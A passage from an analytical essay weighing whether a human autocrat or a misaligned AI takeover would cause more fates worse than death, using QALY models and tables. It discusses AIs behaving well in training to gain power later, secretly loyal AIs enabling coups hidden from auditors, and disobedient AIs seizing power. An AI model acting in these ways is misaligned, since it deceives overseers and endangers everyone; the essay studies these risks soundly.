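Critics of the essay reply that many people enjoy frightening others and having a group they can be cruel to. Habryka answers that such tastes probably don't grow with a ruler's resources, so a tyrant may want a court to terrorise but is unlikely to want a galaxy of victims. Habryka also suspects that such a ruler's ideal victim would be an artificial mind so specialised that it wouldn't really suffer.

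The first answer is good news for the distant future but not for living people, because they are the ones the ruler would have around him. One critic imagines a selfish ruler who never populates the universe and keeps a small society in which everyone lives and dies at his whim. The second answer might work for a ruler who only likes the feeling of power, but not for one who wants revenge on a particular woman, since hurting an imitation would leave her unharmed.

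Habryka also thinks that real fanatics rarely hold power, because keeping it requires a sound mind, but history doesn't support this. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that Hitler, Lenin and Mao were probably fanatics years before they took power. Such people can think realistically about armies and alliances while remaining completely unrealistic about the people they hate.

People alive when an autocrat takes power would first live under him as he is then, with all his grudges and habits. Someone who has been ruthless for 40 years may have come to value ruthlessness for its own sake. Centuries of reflection might make the ruler wiser and kinder, but perhaps too late to help his first prisoners.

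An autocrat rich enough to be kind at little cost could also afford to inflict these fates. If it cost $100,000 a year to keep a prisoner alive and in misery, a million prisoners would cost the owner of that enlarged economy about a millionth of his income. The Soviet camps were costly and inefficient, which gave Stalin's successors a practical reason to empty them. An autocrat who had imprisoned a million people in a rage might never have such a reason. He could stop caring about them and never think to let them out.

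## Which of the two is more likely to do so

An autocrat might torture people simply because he hated them, while a misaligned AI would probably need a less direct reason. Davidson thinks this makes human takeover more dangerous in one respect. His reasoning about cruelty comes to four steps:

1. Some humans are vengeful or sadistic.
2. An AI with alien goals, which have little to do with anything humans care about, would be neither, and developers will try not to reward cruelty in training.
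3. People who seize power are worse than average.
4. A human takeover is therefore more likely than an AI takeover to bring deliberate cruelty.

His wider conclusion, that an AI takeover might be less bad overall, is about the whole future, so someone can reject it and still accept the argument about cruelty. Cruelty is only one cause of fates worse than death, and an AI could produce them through neglect or mistaken goals.

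Some humans are vengeful or sadistic, but it is less clear whether they would still act on those motives after taking power. Davidson concedes that someone who already ruled a world of abundance would have less practical reason to mistreat people, but revenge and sadism could persist even then. In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's essay, one commenter added envy, religious dogma, ritual and notions of justice to the reasons people hurt each other, and pointed out that most goals an AI might have don't require human suffering.

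### Would an AI's goals be alien?

Davidson himself doubts that AI goals will be very alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into broad concepts that humans and AIs both learn, so an AI will probably care about things humans can recognise. That makes alien goals a weaker protection against these fates, because an AI that can care about kindness could also care about punishment.

He therefore also argues from how AI models are trained. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in humans, whereas companies reward AI models for being helpful, harmless and honest. Companies can also monitor a model's behavior, and even some of its reasoning, much more closely than society can monitor a person's.

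Critics on LessWrong doubted that this would work. They argued that a clever enough AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because bad behaviour would stop it from ever getting power, so its good record would be no evidence of its goals. Someone else replied that an AI that plays a kind character in every relevant situation simply is kind. That seems reasonable for the situations developers have tested, but they haven't tested how an AI behaves when it rules the world.

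Models can also learn the wrong goal by accident. One commenter mentioned a system that learned to identify measuring rulers instead of tumours. Davidson expects future training to consist largely of tasks such as programming and research, which software can score automatically. He thinks this could teach AI to make progress every minute, avoid unnecessary work and dislike falling behind schedule.

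These are good reasons to expect AI goals to be unpredictable, but most of them don't suggest that an AI would be cruel. An AI obsessed with finishing its work on time, for example, would be dangerous mainly because it wouldn't care whether it harmed people in the process.

One critic on the Davidson thread claimed, more worryingly, that an AI is about as likely to have goals exactly opposite to the intended ones as to have the intended ones. If 1% of AIs that took over had the right goals, about another 1% would have the opposite goals. That is about 30 times the illustrative rate of 1 in 3,000 takeovers derived from Kokotajlo's estimate. But the critic gave no argument for this in the thread, and ordinary training pushes a model towards the intended goal and away from its opposite. Kokotajlo's estimate is also a guess, but it seems more plausible.

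### What a takeover reveals about the winner

The comparison depends on what the humans and AIs that seize power are like, because the average human or AI will probably never rule the world. Davidson illustrates this with two curves showing how good or bad the values of humans and AIs might be.

The AI curve has a higher average because he expects AIs to be nicer than people, and it is wider because we know much less about what an AI will want. He draws a line at the point where values are bad enough for an AI or a person to seize power. The wider curve has more of its area far beyond that line, so the AIs that take over could be worse than the humans who do, even if AIs are nicer on average.

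To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose human values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI values have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If every human and AI with values below −1 seizes power, the humans who do so average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8.

Davidson then says this line of reasoning isn't quite right, because whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it obeys instructions and respects laws, property and freedom, and only partly on how kind its goals are. A kind but disobedient AI might take over because it thought it could help people. So an AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI obedient, but weaker evidence that they had failed to make it kind.

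The strength of that second piece of evidence depends on how closely willingness to seize power goes with bad values. If *r* is the correlation between them, the average value of those who seize power is

*m* − *r* × *s* × *k*,

where *m* is the original average, *s* is the standard deviation and *k* measures how unusually willing to seize power they are. In the example above, *k* is about 1.53 for humans and 1.27 for AIs. Keeping everything else the same and changing only the correlation gives these results:

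| Correlation | Average values of humans who seize power | Average values of AIs that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| 0.25 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | +1 |

With these numbers, the AIs are worse only if the correlation is above about 0.44. Nobody has measured this correlation for humans or AIs, and it may differ between them. Davidson suspects that selection among humans could be very strong, because the people most willing to seize power are often self-obsessed and callous.

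The curves also don't separate indifference from malice, a distinction that is crucial for living people. An AI that kills everyone to build factories and a sadist who keeps everyone alive to hurt them both have terrible values, but the AI might cause no fates worse than death while the sadist causes billions. The bad end of the AI curve is probably mostly indifference to people, whereas the bad end of the human curve contains more malice. The argument about cruelty could therefore be right even if the AIs that take over have worse values than the humans who do.

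### Do coups select for cruel rulers?

The philosopher Will MacAskill, who works with Davidson at Forethought, has given three reasons to fear a global dictator. The struggle for power favours people who are Machiavellian, sadistic or have similar traits. Once someone has won it, nobody can argue with him publicly, which removes one of the main ways moral views have improved. Finally, a dictator who owns everything has nobody with different moral views to trade with.

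The lack of trade mostly affects how well humanity uses its resources in the long run. The other two problems would affect living people directly, since their ruler would be more likely to start out cruel and less likely to improve.

Manipulativeness, sadism and other dark traits tend to occur together. A power struggle that rewards manipulation could therefore bring some sadists to power, even if sadism itself doesn't help them win.

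A reader of MacAskill's work doubted that this pattern would continue. Someone who took over with AI might need less political manoeuvring and less desire to dominate people than past dictators did, but more technical foresight and a better understanding of the stakes. The reader also objected that MacAskill was comparing dictators with an ideal person rather than an average one. AI persuasion might ruin public debate even without a dictator, and a wise dictator could create new ways to improve his own moral views.

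This doubt is more convincing for some takeovers than others. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson describes how a president who openly insisted that military robots be loyal to him could punish people who objected, then ignore one limit on his power after another. This would reward the same ruthlessness as ordinary politics. The head of an AI company would depend more on technical skill and secrecy, since he would have to hide his AI's loyalty to him from auditors and his own staff.

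One commenter on Davidson's essay worried that companies might build very powerful AI but fail to protect it, allowing a thief to take power. The thief would have to be able and willing to infiltrate a large company or the US government, and the commenter thought the typical result would be worse than a typical AI takeover. With better security, less alarming people might end up in control.

Recklessness could also affect who tries to seize power. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that an executive who could give an AI a secret loyalty should fear that it already had one of its own. Even a 1 in 20 chance of starting an AI takeover seems too risky for someone with a comfortable life. Davidson replied that companies might accept similar risks whenever they release a powerful model, so the danger wouldn't necessarily stop an executive. If Filan is right, the people who went ahead would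 be unusually willing to risk everyone's lives, which would make them dangerous rulers but not necessarily cruel ones.

AIs that attempt a takeover may also be a selected group. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill discussed paying misaligned AIs not to attempt one. He imagined an AI with an even chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it valued every dollar equally, it would want more than $500 trillion to give up the attempt. An AI that preferred a modest but certain reward would accept far less. The AIs that still tried to take over at such odds would therefore tend to be those that value every dollar equally, however many they have, and they might be less willing to delay their factories to keep people alive. An AI that was certain to win would not be gambling, so its takeover would reveal less about it.

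Given these arguments, an autocrat would probably be more callous than an average person. The case that he would be sadistic is weaker, since the guess is that only about 10% of absolute rulers have more sadism than empathy. But one ruler's malice could affect everyone, so even a 10% chance of such a ruler would be alarming.

### Who would be left to suffer

In the discussion of Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo recalled that the comparison between human and AI takeover had been a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies s-risks, when he was there. As he remembered it, he and various others had concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover. Davidson's arguments left him with the same impression, though with significant uncertainty.

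One reason to prefer a human ruler is that he seems less likely to kill everyone. Another critic argued that almost no competent human wants humanity to go extinct, whereas an AI might cause extinction as a side effect of many goals. Someone replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed supporters, but if he could have replaced people with whatever he preferred, he might have killed more than 95% of them.

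People's desires usually involve other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. Althaus and Baumann note that Hitler, Mao and Stalin spent enormous resources on personality cults, which are pointless without an audience. A future autocrat might find AI companions funnier and more attractive than humans, and stop caring whether humans survived. But if he wanted real people to worship or fear him, he would have to keep them alive.

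In that case, the desire that kept people alive could also make them miserable. One commenter on the Davidson thread expected a dictator to leave most of the universe in pretty good condition, but thought conditions would be worse in places he could easily communicate with and bad wherever he could see for himself. Living people would mostly be in those nearer places. Others objected that many people have ugly political beliefs about how everyone should live, and that these could affect far more people than a desire to frighten one's own courtiers.

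### An AI humane enough to spare people

Davidson's optimism about AI is only partly reassuring for living people, because some of the reasons to expect an AI takeover to kill fewer people are also reasons to worry about the survivors. An AI with alien goals would rarely want to hurt anyone, but it would probably leave few people alive. Many more would survive under an AI that cared about people, but such an AI would also be closer to a near miss, in which its values are almost right but wrong in a way that could make people suffer.

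These invented figures show how the incidence of fates worse than death could be highest when an AI is only partly humane.

| The AI's goals | People who survive | Survivors with a fate worse than death | Incidence among all living people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Partly humane, with serious mistakes | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Humane but disobedient | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

For simplicity, the table counts only fates that begin after the killing stops, so it leaves out people who suffer for a long time before dying in the takeover.

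A commenter on the Davidson thread imagined that a superintelligent version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, might still try to be nice but have a strange idea of what that involved. It might lock people somewhere safe and drug them into eternal bliss. The commenter didn't think this particular outcome was very realistic, but used it to show how little we know about how such an AI would interpret an instruction to be kind. It would be worse if the AI locked people somewhere safe but didn't make them happy.

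Partly humane AIs may also be the most relevant to people deciding whether to work on alignment. As another commenter pointed out, that work makes the most difference when developers only just succeed or only just fail. An AI they only just failed to align would be more likely to keep some human values.

This concern doesn't refute Davidson. An AI with good values might treat people well, and a near miss would last only if a very intelligent AI kept making a serious mistake. Developers could also try to prevent the worst mistakes. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the character companies give their AI could affect how good the world would be even after an AI takeover, because a misaligned AI could have a wide range of goals. An AI might keep a strong aversion to causing suffering even if its training failed to keep it obedient.

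Developers can't assume that a smart AI will have that aversion. A Forethought podcast episode on handing decisions to AI discusses why smart AIs wouldn't necessarily converge on good values, and how rejecting moral conclusions that seem weird to humans might lock in mediocre values. Mediocre values might still rule out torture, but they would be a poor guide to unfamiliar choices about people's minds.

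### When an autocrat depends on AI

An autocrat would see, decide and act through AI, so his subjects' lives would depend on how it responded to a cruel order.

An AI might refuse an autocrat's order to torture people. MacAskill describes a range of possible AIs, from one that obeys every order to one that follows only its own goals. Existing models are in between, since they will help with most tasks but refuse to help someone make smallpox. An AI might similarly help a president gain power through a series of orders that each looked legal, then refuse to torture his enemies.

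If a ruler's AI refused to hurt his enemies, they would be much safer, but he could retrain it, use a different one or hire human guards. Refusing an order also protects people less than stopping others from carrying it out. Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed if 10% of the AIs were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. A prisoner might be no better off if most of the ruler's AIs refused to hurt her but didn't stop the rest.

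An AI that reliably stopped all torture and couldn't be retrained by the ruler would protect people much better. But it could overrule him on something he cared about, so he would no longer have effectively all power. People would then depend on the AI's judgement as well as his.

Tests of current models are weak evidence about what an autocrat's AI would refuse to do. *The Dictatorship Eval* measures how models respond to explicit and subtle requests for help with authoritarian aims. It can't show whether someone inside a government or an AI company could use special access to get more help, and an autocrat would have more access than anyone. Governments may also press companies to remove refusals. MacAskill mentioned reports of a dispute between the US government and Anthropic over military and national security work that Claude would not do.

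If the AI did everything the autocrat wanted, his subjects would lose the protection that reluctant officials and soldiers can give. But the AI could still influence him without disobeying. MacAskill contrasts AI that works out what someone most wants at that moment with AI that helps them reflect on their values. If an enraged ruler ordered a whole city punished, an AI that asked whether he would still want this next week might save the city.

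AI advice could also prevent some suffering that nobody intends. Davidson thinks human rulers would be more likely than AIs to make disastrous mistakes, for instance when responding to threats, and considers this very important. But he notes that a human who followed AI advice could do as well as an AI, so this is a reason to fear an autocrat who ignores such advice more than one who follows it.

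The autocrat might also lose power to his own AI. Suppose he holds ten million prisoners whose lives have a QALY weight of −1. If the AI replaces him after five years and immediately kills everyone, the prisoners' total is −50 million QALYs. If he instead rules for 40 years and keeps them all alive, it is −400 million. The AI takeover would be better for the prisoners but a disaster for everyone whose life was still worth living.

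An AI trained to serve a cruel ruler might keep the prisons running, and then the prisoners would get no such release. Davidson's hope that developers will avoid rewarding cruelty wouldn't apply, because this ruler's developers would have rewarded it. MacAskill also discussed whether training an AI to obey any order could make it resemble people who would obey any order, whom he called psychopaths. He said this was an empirical question, but the experiments on emergent misalignment make it a reasonable worry.

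An AI that had been controlled by a cruel human before it took over might pursue a distorted version of his already terrible goals. The risk of deliberate cruelty after an AI takeover could therefore depend on whether such a person had controlled the AI first. If he had only trained it to run factories and guard borders, there would be less reason to expect it to be crueller than any other misaligned AI.

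### If the takeover happens

Davidson told AXRP that AI-enabled coups were maybe the second most important risk from AI, after AI takeover, although he thought extra work on coups would do more good because they get less attention. This ranking is consistent with his view that human takeover might be worse, because a less harmful takeover can still be the more important risk if it is more likely.

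In the discussion of Davidson's essay, one participant argued that if alignment is very difficult, AI takeover is more likely and would probably have worse results. But worse results could mean more deaths without more suffering. Someone who becomes more pessimistic about alignment might reasonably expect more AI takeovers but fewer near misses among them.

If a takeover happens, an autocrat seems more likely than a misaligned AI to cause fates worse than death. He would probably leave more people alive, and he is more likely to want some of them to suffer. The main reason for doubt is that a near miss could affect billions of people and last much longer than one man's grudges. Redwood Research's guess that about half of living people would die in an AI takeover is also speculative, and the rest of the comparison depends on how many people survive.

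| | Misaligned AI takeover | Human takeover | Direction of the evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | Perhaps half of living people on average, with a substantial chance of none | Probably most people, unless the ruler wants to replace them or destroy whole groups | More survivors under an autocrat | Moderate for the direction, weak for the numbers |
| Incidence | Probably low if the AI is indifferent, but potentially very high in a near miss | From a few personal enemies to entire nations or religions | Higher under an autocrat in typical cases, but unclear in the worst ones | Weak |
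| Severity | Mostly neglect, confinement or altered minds, with deliberate torment probably rare | Includes revenge, sadism and punishment for its own sake | Worse under an autocrat | Moderate for human motives, weak for AI motives |
| Duration | Often short because people die, but potentially centuries if the AI wants them alive | Can end if he dies, relents or loses power, unless technology prevents this | Longer under an AI that keeps people alive, but shorter under one that doesn't | Weak |

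## What these fates add to the calculation for living people

An autocrat seems more likely than a misaligned AI to cause fates worse than death, but would probably kill fewer people. Someone who cares only about living people needs a way to weigh these dangers against each other. Bostrom's model of when existing people should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything) is a good starting point because it already weighs the risk of death against the hope of a longer and better life. It leaves out fates worse than death, but adding them takes only one extra term.

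### Forty years or 1,400

Some writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because people will die without superintelligence too, currently at a rate of 170,000 a day.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that without it, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which is about 0.07% a year in rich countries. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

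If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true if *x* is below about 97%. The limit is even higher if life after a successful launch would be better than life now, and much lower if superintelligence added only 20 years.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life is as good as now | Life is twice as good | Life is ten times as good |
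|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Bostrom told one commenter that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, and another that he did not mean a 97% risk was acceptable. In his later models, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. For example, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. He suggests moving quickly towards very capable AI and then perhaps pausing briefly before fully deploying it, though he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

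In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom isn't satisfied by that disclaimer. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a 1,000-year life, and complains that the paper never mentions consent. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Consenting to a risk of dying doesn't mean consenting to a risk of lifelong torment, which someone might still refuse.

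In Bostrom's model, every quality weight is positive and the catastrophe is death, so nothing can be worse than death and an extra survivor always improves the outcome. He remarks that the highest tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be 100%, because such an AI might not kill everyone. If it killed half of living people and the rest lived for 1,400 years at today's quality, the average would be 700 years, far more than 40. But the higher average is an improvement only if the survivors are better off alive than dead.

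### The objection about servitude

A commenter on a forum copy of Bostrom's paper objected that it compares only three futures: people live normal lives and die, AI gives everyone long lives, or AI kills everyone. The commenter added a fourth, in which large numbers of people end up in inescapable servitude, and thought this was a typical result of near misses, including one in which AI obeys powerful people who then dominate everyone else forever. By the definitions used here, that last case would be a human takeover rather than a near miss, because the AI would be doing what its controllers wanted.

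One person replied that Bostrom had deliberately left such cases out. His paper covers only "mundane" considerations, which educated people wouldn't find outlandish, and sets aside "arcane" ones such as aliens, digital minds and trade between superintelligences. The person thought extreme suffering counted as arcane.

Another participant answered that fates worse than death are "hardly arcane" because they happen every day. Medicine that could cure every disease and stop ageing would also let someone inflict much worse fates than anyone can today. This seems right, since a model in which people can live for 1,400 years includes the technology that would make a 1,400-year imprisonment possible.

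The paper mentions totalitarianism as a danger of pausing AI. Bostrom worries that enforcing a pause could require a powerful system of control, and that a pause with an exemption for national security could make an AI-assisted coup more likely. These are reasonable worries, but launching superintelligence could also put someone in total control. A full comparison would have to include the risk of totalitarianism from both pausing and launching.

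The other main reply was that rulers may be selfish without being cruel. One participant imagined a selfish ruler who let everyone live forever in luxury but brainwashed them to be grateful to him, and thought this would still be much better than the present world. The original commenter answered that powerful people want to feel socially dominant, which has often led them to mistreat others.

Someone else pointed out that many players of the video game Minecraft don't torture its villagers, though they can do whatever they like to them. Another participant admitted to torturing quite a few, and said that people like them couldn't be trusted with such power over real people. The villagers feel nothing, so this is weak evidence either way.

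A paper about a narrower question can reasonably leave out servitude, but that doesn't make the risk of servitude small. The argument that rulers are merely selfish is relevant to the size of that risk, because it is a good reason to doubt that most people under an autocrat would be tormented. But we would still have to decide how to count the grateful citizens, who raise the same problem as the teacher who learned to love the regime.

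### Adding a third outcome

Suppose a takeover can end in one of three ways for a living woman. She may die, survive with a life worth living, or have a fate worse than death. If *d* is her chance of dying and *w* is her chance of a fate worse than death, the expected value of her future in QALYs is

(1 − *d* − *w*)*qL* − *wsT*.

In this formula, *q* is the quality weight of an ordinary survivor's life and *L* is its length in years. The bad fate lasts for *T* years, each with a value of −*s*. Death has a value of 0. Someone whom a ruler torments for ten years and then kills counts toward *w*, not *d*.

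For an average living person, *w* is also the expected share of people who suffer a fate worse than death. If there is a 10% chance that the ruler would inflict such a fate on a fifth of humanity, and otherwise on nobody, *w* is 2%.

Moving one percentage point of probability from survival to death loses 1% of *qL*. Moving it to a fate worse than death loses the same amount and adds 1% of *sT* in suffering. One point of *w* therefore costs as much as

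1 + *sT*/(*qL*)

points of *d*. In Bostrom's case, *q* is 1 and *L* is 1,400. If the bad fate also lasts for 1,400 years, one point of *w* costs as much as two points of death risk when *s* is 1, and as much as eleven when *s* is 10. His choice of 1,400 years makes no difference to these ratios, because the same number appears above and below the line.

Launching superintelligence is then better than 40 more ordinary years if *d* + (1 + *s*)*w* is below 97.1%. The table gives the highest chance of a fate worse than death at which launching is still better.

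| Chance of death (*d*) | *s* = 1 | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 8.8% | 0.96% |
| 20% | 38.6% | 7.0% | 0.76% |
| 50% | 23.6% | 4.3% | 0.47% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.17% |

The row for 50% is relevant to Bostrom's remark about a 100% chance of misalignment. If a misaligned AI were certain to take over, killed half of living people and let the rest live for 1,400 years, launching it would still look worthwhile on his assumptions, unless more than 4.3% of living people had fates with a severity of 10.

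The length of the bad fate matters as much as its severity. If its victims lived for only 40 years while everyone else lived for 1,400, a point of *w* would be as bad as only 1.03 points of death risk when *s* is 1, and 1.29 when *s* is 10. Most of the loss would be the 1,400 good years that the victims would also have missed if they had died.

### The two takeovers with invented numbers

The same formula can compare a misaligned AI with an autocrat. In the illustrative inputs below, the death rate under the AI is Greenblatt's guess that about half of living people would die, and the other figures are invented.

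| | Misaligned AI | Autocrat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of death (*d*) | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of a fate worse than death (*w*) | 0% | To be found |
| Quality of other survivors' lives (*q*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length of other survivors' lives (*L*) | 40 years | 40 years |
| Severity of the bad fate (*s*) | Not needed | 1 |

The AI takeover is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 10 QALYs to an average person. If the autocrat's victims also live for 40 years, his takeover is worth

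(0.95 − *w*) × 20 − 40*w* = 19 − 60*w*.

This falls below 10 when *w* is above 15%. The autocrat would have to inflict a fate worse than death on about 1.2 billion of the world's eight billion people before his rule was worse for an average person than the AI's.

Now suppose that, with everything else unchanged, he uses life extension to keep only his victims alive, each for 1,400 years. The value becomes 19 − 1,420*w*, and the threshold falls to about 0.6%, or 51 million people.

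Life extension doesn't always make cruelty much more important. If every survivor under both rulers lives for 1,400 years, the AI takeover is worth 350 QALYs and the autocrat's is worth 665 − 2,100*w*. The threshold goes back up to 15%, because everyone's good years have increased by the same proportion as the victims' bad ones.

| Who lives for 1,400 years | Value of the AI takeover | The autocrat is worse if *w* is above |
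|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 QALYs | 15% |
| Only the autocrat's victims | 10 QALYs | 0.6% |
| All survivors under both rulers | 350 QALYs | 15% |
| All survivors under the autocrat, but none under the AI | 10 QALYs | 31% |
| All survivors under the AI, but none under the autocrat | 350 QALYs | He is worse at any *w* |

Prolonged suffering therefore greatly changes the comparison when the victims live much longer than everyone else. If only some ordinary people got long lives, the threshold would be somewhere in between.

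### Would a ruler prolong only his victims' lives?

A commenter asked why Bostrom assumes that everyone would get a longer life. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived longer, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. An autocrat who kept life-extending treatment for himself and his friends would do little for the average person. If he also gave it to his prisoners, he could do a great deal of harm by prolonging their suffering.

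But a treatment cheap enough for 51 million prisoners would probably be cheap enough for everyone. The ruler would have to withhold it from billions of people who had done nothing to offend him, which hatred of the prisoners would not explain. He might do so because he wanted them to depend on him or thought a natural death was proper.

The autocrat might more plausibly prolong the lives of a few personal enemies. If 5,000 victims each suffered for 1,400 years at a severity of 1, their suffering would be appalling, but the average loss across eight billion living people would be about 0.0009 QALYs, or less than eight hours of healthy life. This would cancel the autocrat's advantage of 9 QALYs over the AI only if each year of suffering were about 10,000 times as bad as a year of full health is good.

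A 1,400-year sentence also requires the regime, or at least its machines, to last that long. If the victims instead suffered for 100 years and then died, the threshold would be 7.5%.

Long sentences also matter less if people care less about the distant future. Bostrom's later models allow for this with a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth less than twice as much as one of 40 years. In his choice between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk of death falls from 97% to about 44%. In the comparison of takeovers, the threshold when only the victims live longer rises from 0.6% to almost 10%.

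Discounting future suffering seems a poor reason to worry less about the victims. At a 3% annual discount rate, a prisoner's 500th year counts for less than a millionth as much as her first, although she may suffer just as much in it. People may be free to give their own distant future little weight when they decide what to risk, but the prisoner would have no reason to agree while living through that year.

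### How bad can a year be?

A severity of 1 means that one bad year cancels one year of full health. Many health values go no lower than −1, but according to *The QALY is ableist*, researchers set that limit "rather arbitrarily".

Even the raw score of −39 that some interviews allow is only the lowest the method can record, and human suffering can be worse. In *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, for example, the questions covered ten years in steps of three months, so respondents could not say that nearly ten healthy years would fail to make up for even three months in a given health state.

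Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, argue that pleasure and pain vary far more than a 0-to-10 scale can capture. They propose that the most intense experiences people can have are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. They surveyed 97 adults about the two most painful and two most pleasurable experiences they could remember, and found tentative support for the idea.

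This is a reason to take values of *s* above 1 seriously, but not to settle on 10 or 100. The survey was small and relied on memory. The hypothesis also compares the worst pain with the mildest, whereas *s* compares a whole bad year with a year of full health. An hour of pain 100 times worse than a mild headache could still leave the severity of the whole year far below 100. Even if a torturer tried to keep the pain constantly at its worst, the victim would sometimes sleep or lose consciousness.

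The table keeps the other inputs the same and changes only the severity.

| Severity of each bad year (*s*) | Threshold if victims live for 40 years | Threshold if only victims live for 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 15% | 0.63% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 0.064% |
| 39 | 0.57% | 0.016% |
| 100 | 0.22% | 0.0064% |

With a severity of 100 and 1,400-year sentences for victims alone, the autocrat would be worse if he did this to more than about 510,000 people. A severity of 0.2 might describe permanent repression that made life slightly worse than death. To be worse in that case, the autocrat would have to impose it on almost a third of living people, which a world ruler could easily do.

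Severity might also change over time. *Mapping EQ-5D utilities to GBD 2010 and GBD 2013 disability weights* cites studies in which people found poor states of health more intolerable the longer they lasted. But many locked-in patients adapted to their condition. No study of health covers a period close to 1,400 years.

Additional good years may be worth less to someone who has already had many, so Bostrom gives each extra QALY less weight than the one before. On his main assumption, 1,400 years of full health are worth about 14 times as much as 40, rather than 35 times. His function works only for positive totals, so it doesn't cover a life worth −1,400 QALYs. If additional bad years didn't also count for less, fates worse than death would matter more than under the simple formula, even if everyone lived equally long.

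### Changing what the AI does

The comparison depends heavily on Greenblatt's estimate of deaths, which is a rough guess. The next table uses a severity of 1 and keeps the autocrat's death rate at 5%.

| Share of people the AI kills | Threshold if victims live for 40 years | Threshold if only victims live for 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7% | 0.07% |
| 25% | 6.7% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 15% | 0.63% |
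| 75% | 23% | 0.99% |
| 100% | 32% | 1.3% |

Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a misaligned AI would kill everyone should therefore tolerate a much crueller autocrat than someone who expects the AI to spare most people. If the AI would kill at most 5% of people and cause no fates worse than death, the autocrat has no advantage over the AI, and any cruelty makes him the worse ruler.

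The share of people the autocrat kills matters in the same way. If he killed a quarter of living people instead of a twentieth, the threshold for 40-year fates would fall from 15% to 8.3%.

The calculation so far assumes that the AI causes no fates worse than death. If its victims suffer as badly and for as long as the autocrat's, each percentage point of *w* under the AI raises the autocrat's threshold by one point. For example, if the AI kills half of people and torments 5%, the threshold is 20% rather than 15%.

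A near miss could have a far larger effect. One of the invented AIs in the previous section, which was partly humane, killed 10% of people and left 4.5% with fates worse than death. If those fates last for 40 years at a severity of 1, this AI takeover is worth 15.3 QALYs to an average person, which is more than the takeover by the indifferent AI. Under the same assumptions, the autocrat is worse than this AI if *w* is above about 6%.

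But if the partly humane AI keeps only its victims alive for 1,400 years, its takeover is worth −45.9 QALYs. A takeover by an autocrat who killed 5% of people and made everyone else suffer for 40 years would be worth −38. So a near miss that affected fewer than one person in twenty could be worse than the cruellest possible autocrat who could not prolong life. This is the main reason not to treat the AI's *w* as zero just because deliberate torment seems unlikely.

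The lives of ordinary survivors could matter even more than any of this. If the autocrat's repression lowered their quality weight from 0.5 to 0.26, his takeover would be slightly worse than the indifferent AI's even if nobody had a fate worse than death. Billions of people would have lives only slightly better than death. An AI's takeover would likewise be worse if it kept its survivors in a bleak shelter.

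### Beside the historical camps

The invented thresholds are easier to interpret alongside what real governments have done. The table shows whether an autocrat who imprisoned people at each historical rate would be worse than the AI that kills half of humanity, assuming that every prisoner has a fate worse than death.

| Share of the population held | 40 years, *s* = 1 (threshold 15%) | 40 years, *s* = 10 (2.1%) | Only victims live 1,400 years, *s* = 1 (0.63%) | Only victims live 1,400 years, *s* = 10 (0.064%) |
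|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean political camps: 0.3% to 0.5% | No | No | No | Yes |
| Soviet camps and colonies, 1950: 1.4% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet camps, colonies and special settlements, 1953: 2.8% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With ordinary lifespans and a severity of 1, even a world run like Stalin's Soviet Union would be better for an average person than an AI takeover that killed half of humanity. About 18 million people passed through the Soviet camps and colonies over the years, equal to roughly a tenth of the 1950 population, which is also below 15%. Of the regimes considered here, only the Khmer Rouge imposed terrible conditions on a clearly larger share of a whole country, and it ruled for less than four years.

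Many Soviet prisoners went home, so assuming that every prisoner has a fate worse than death exaggerates the case against the autocrat. However, just under half of the Soviet camp prisoners would need to have such a fate for the answer to stay "yes" in the column for 1,400 years and a severity of 1.

A world ruler might be nothing like these governments. If there were a 10% chance of a ruler who imprisoned people at the rate of the Soviet camps, and *w* was otherwise zero, the overall *w* would be 0.14%, which is higher than only the last column's threshold. But an autocrat with AI guards and abundant resources could also exceed every rate in the table.

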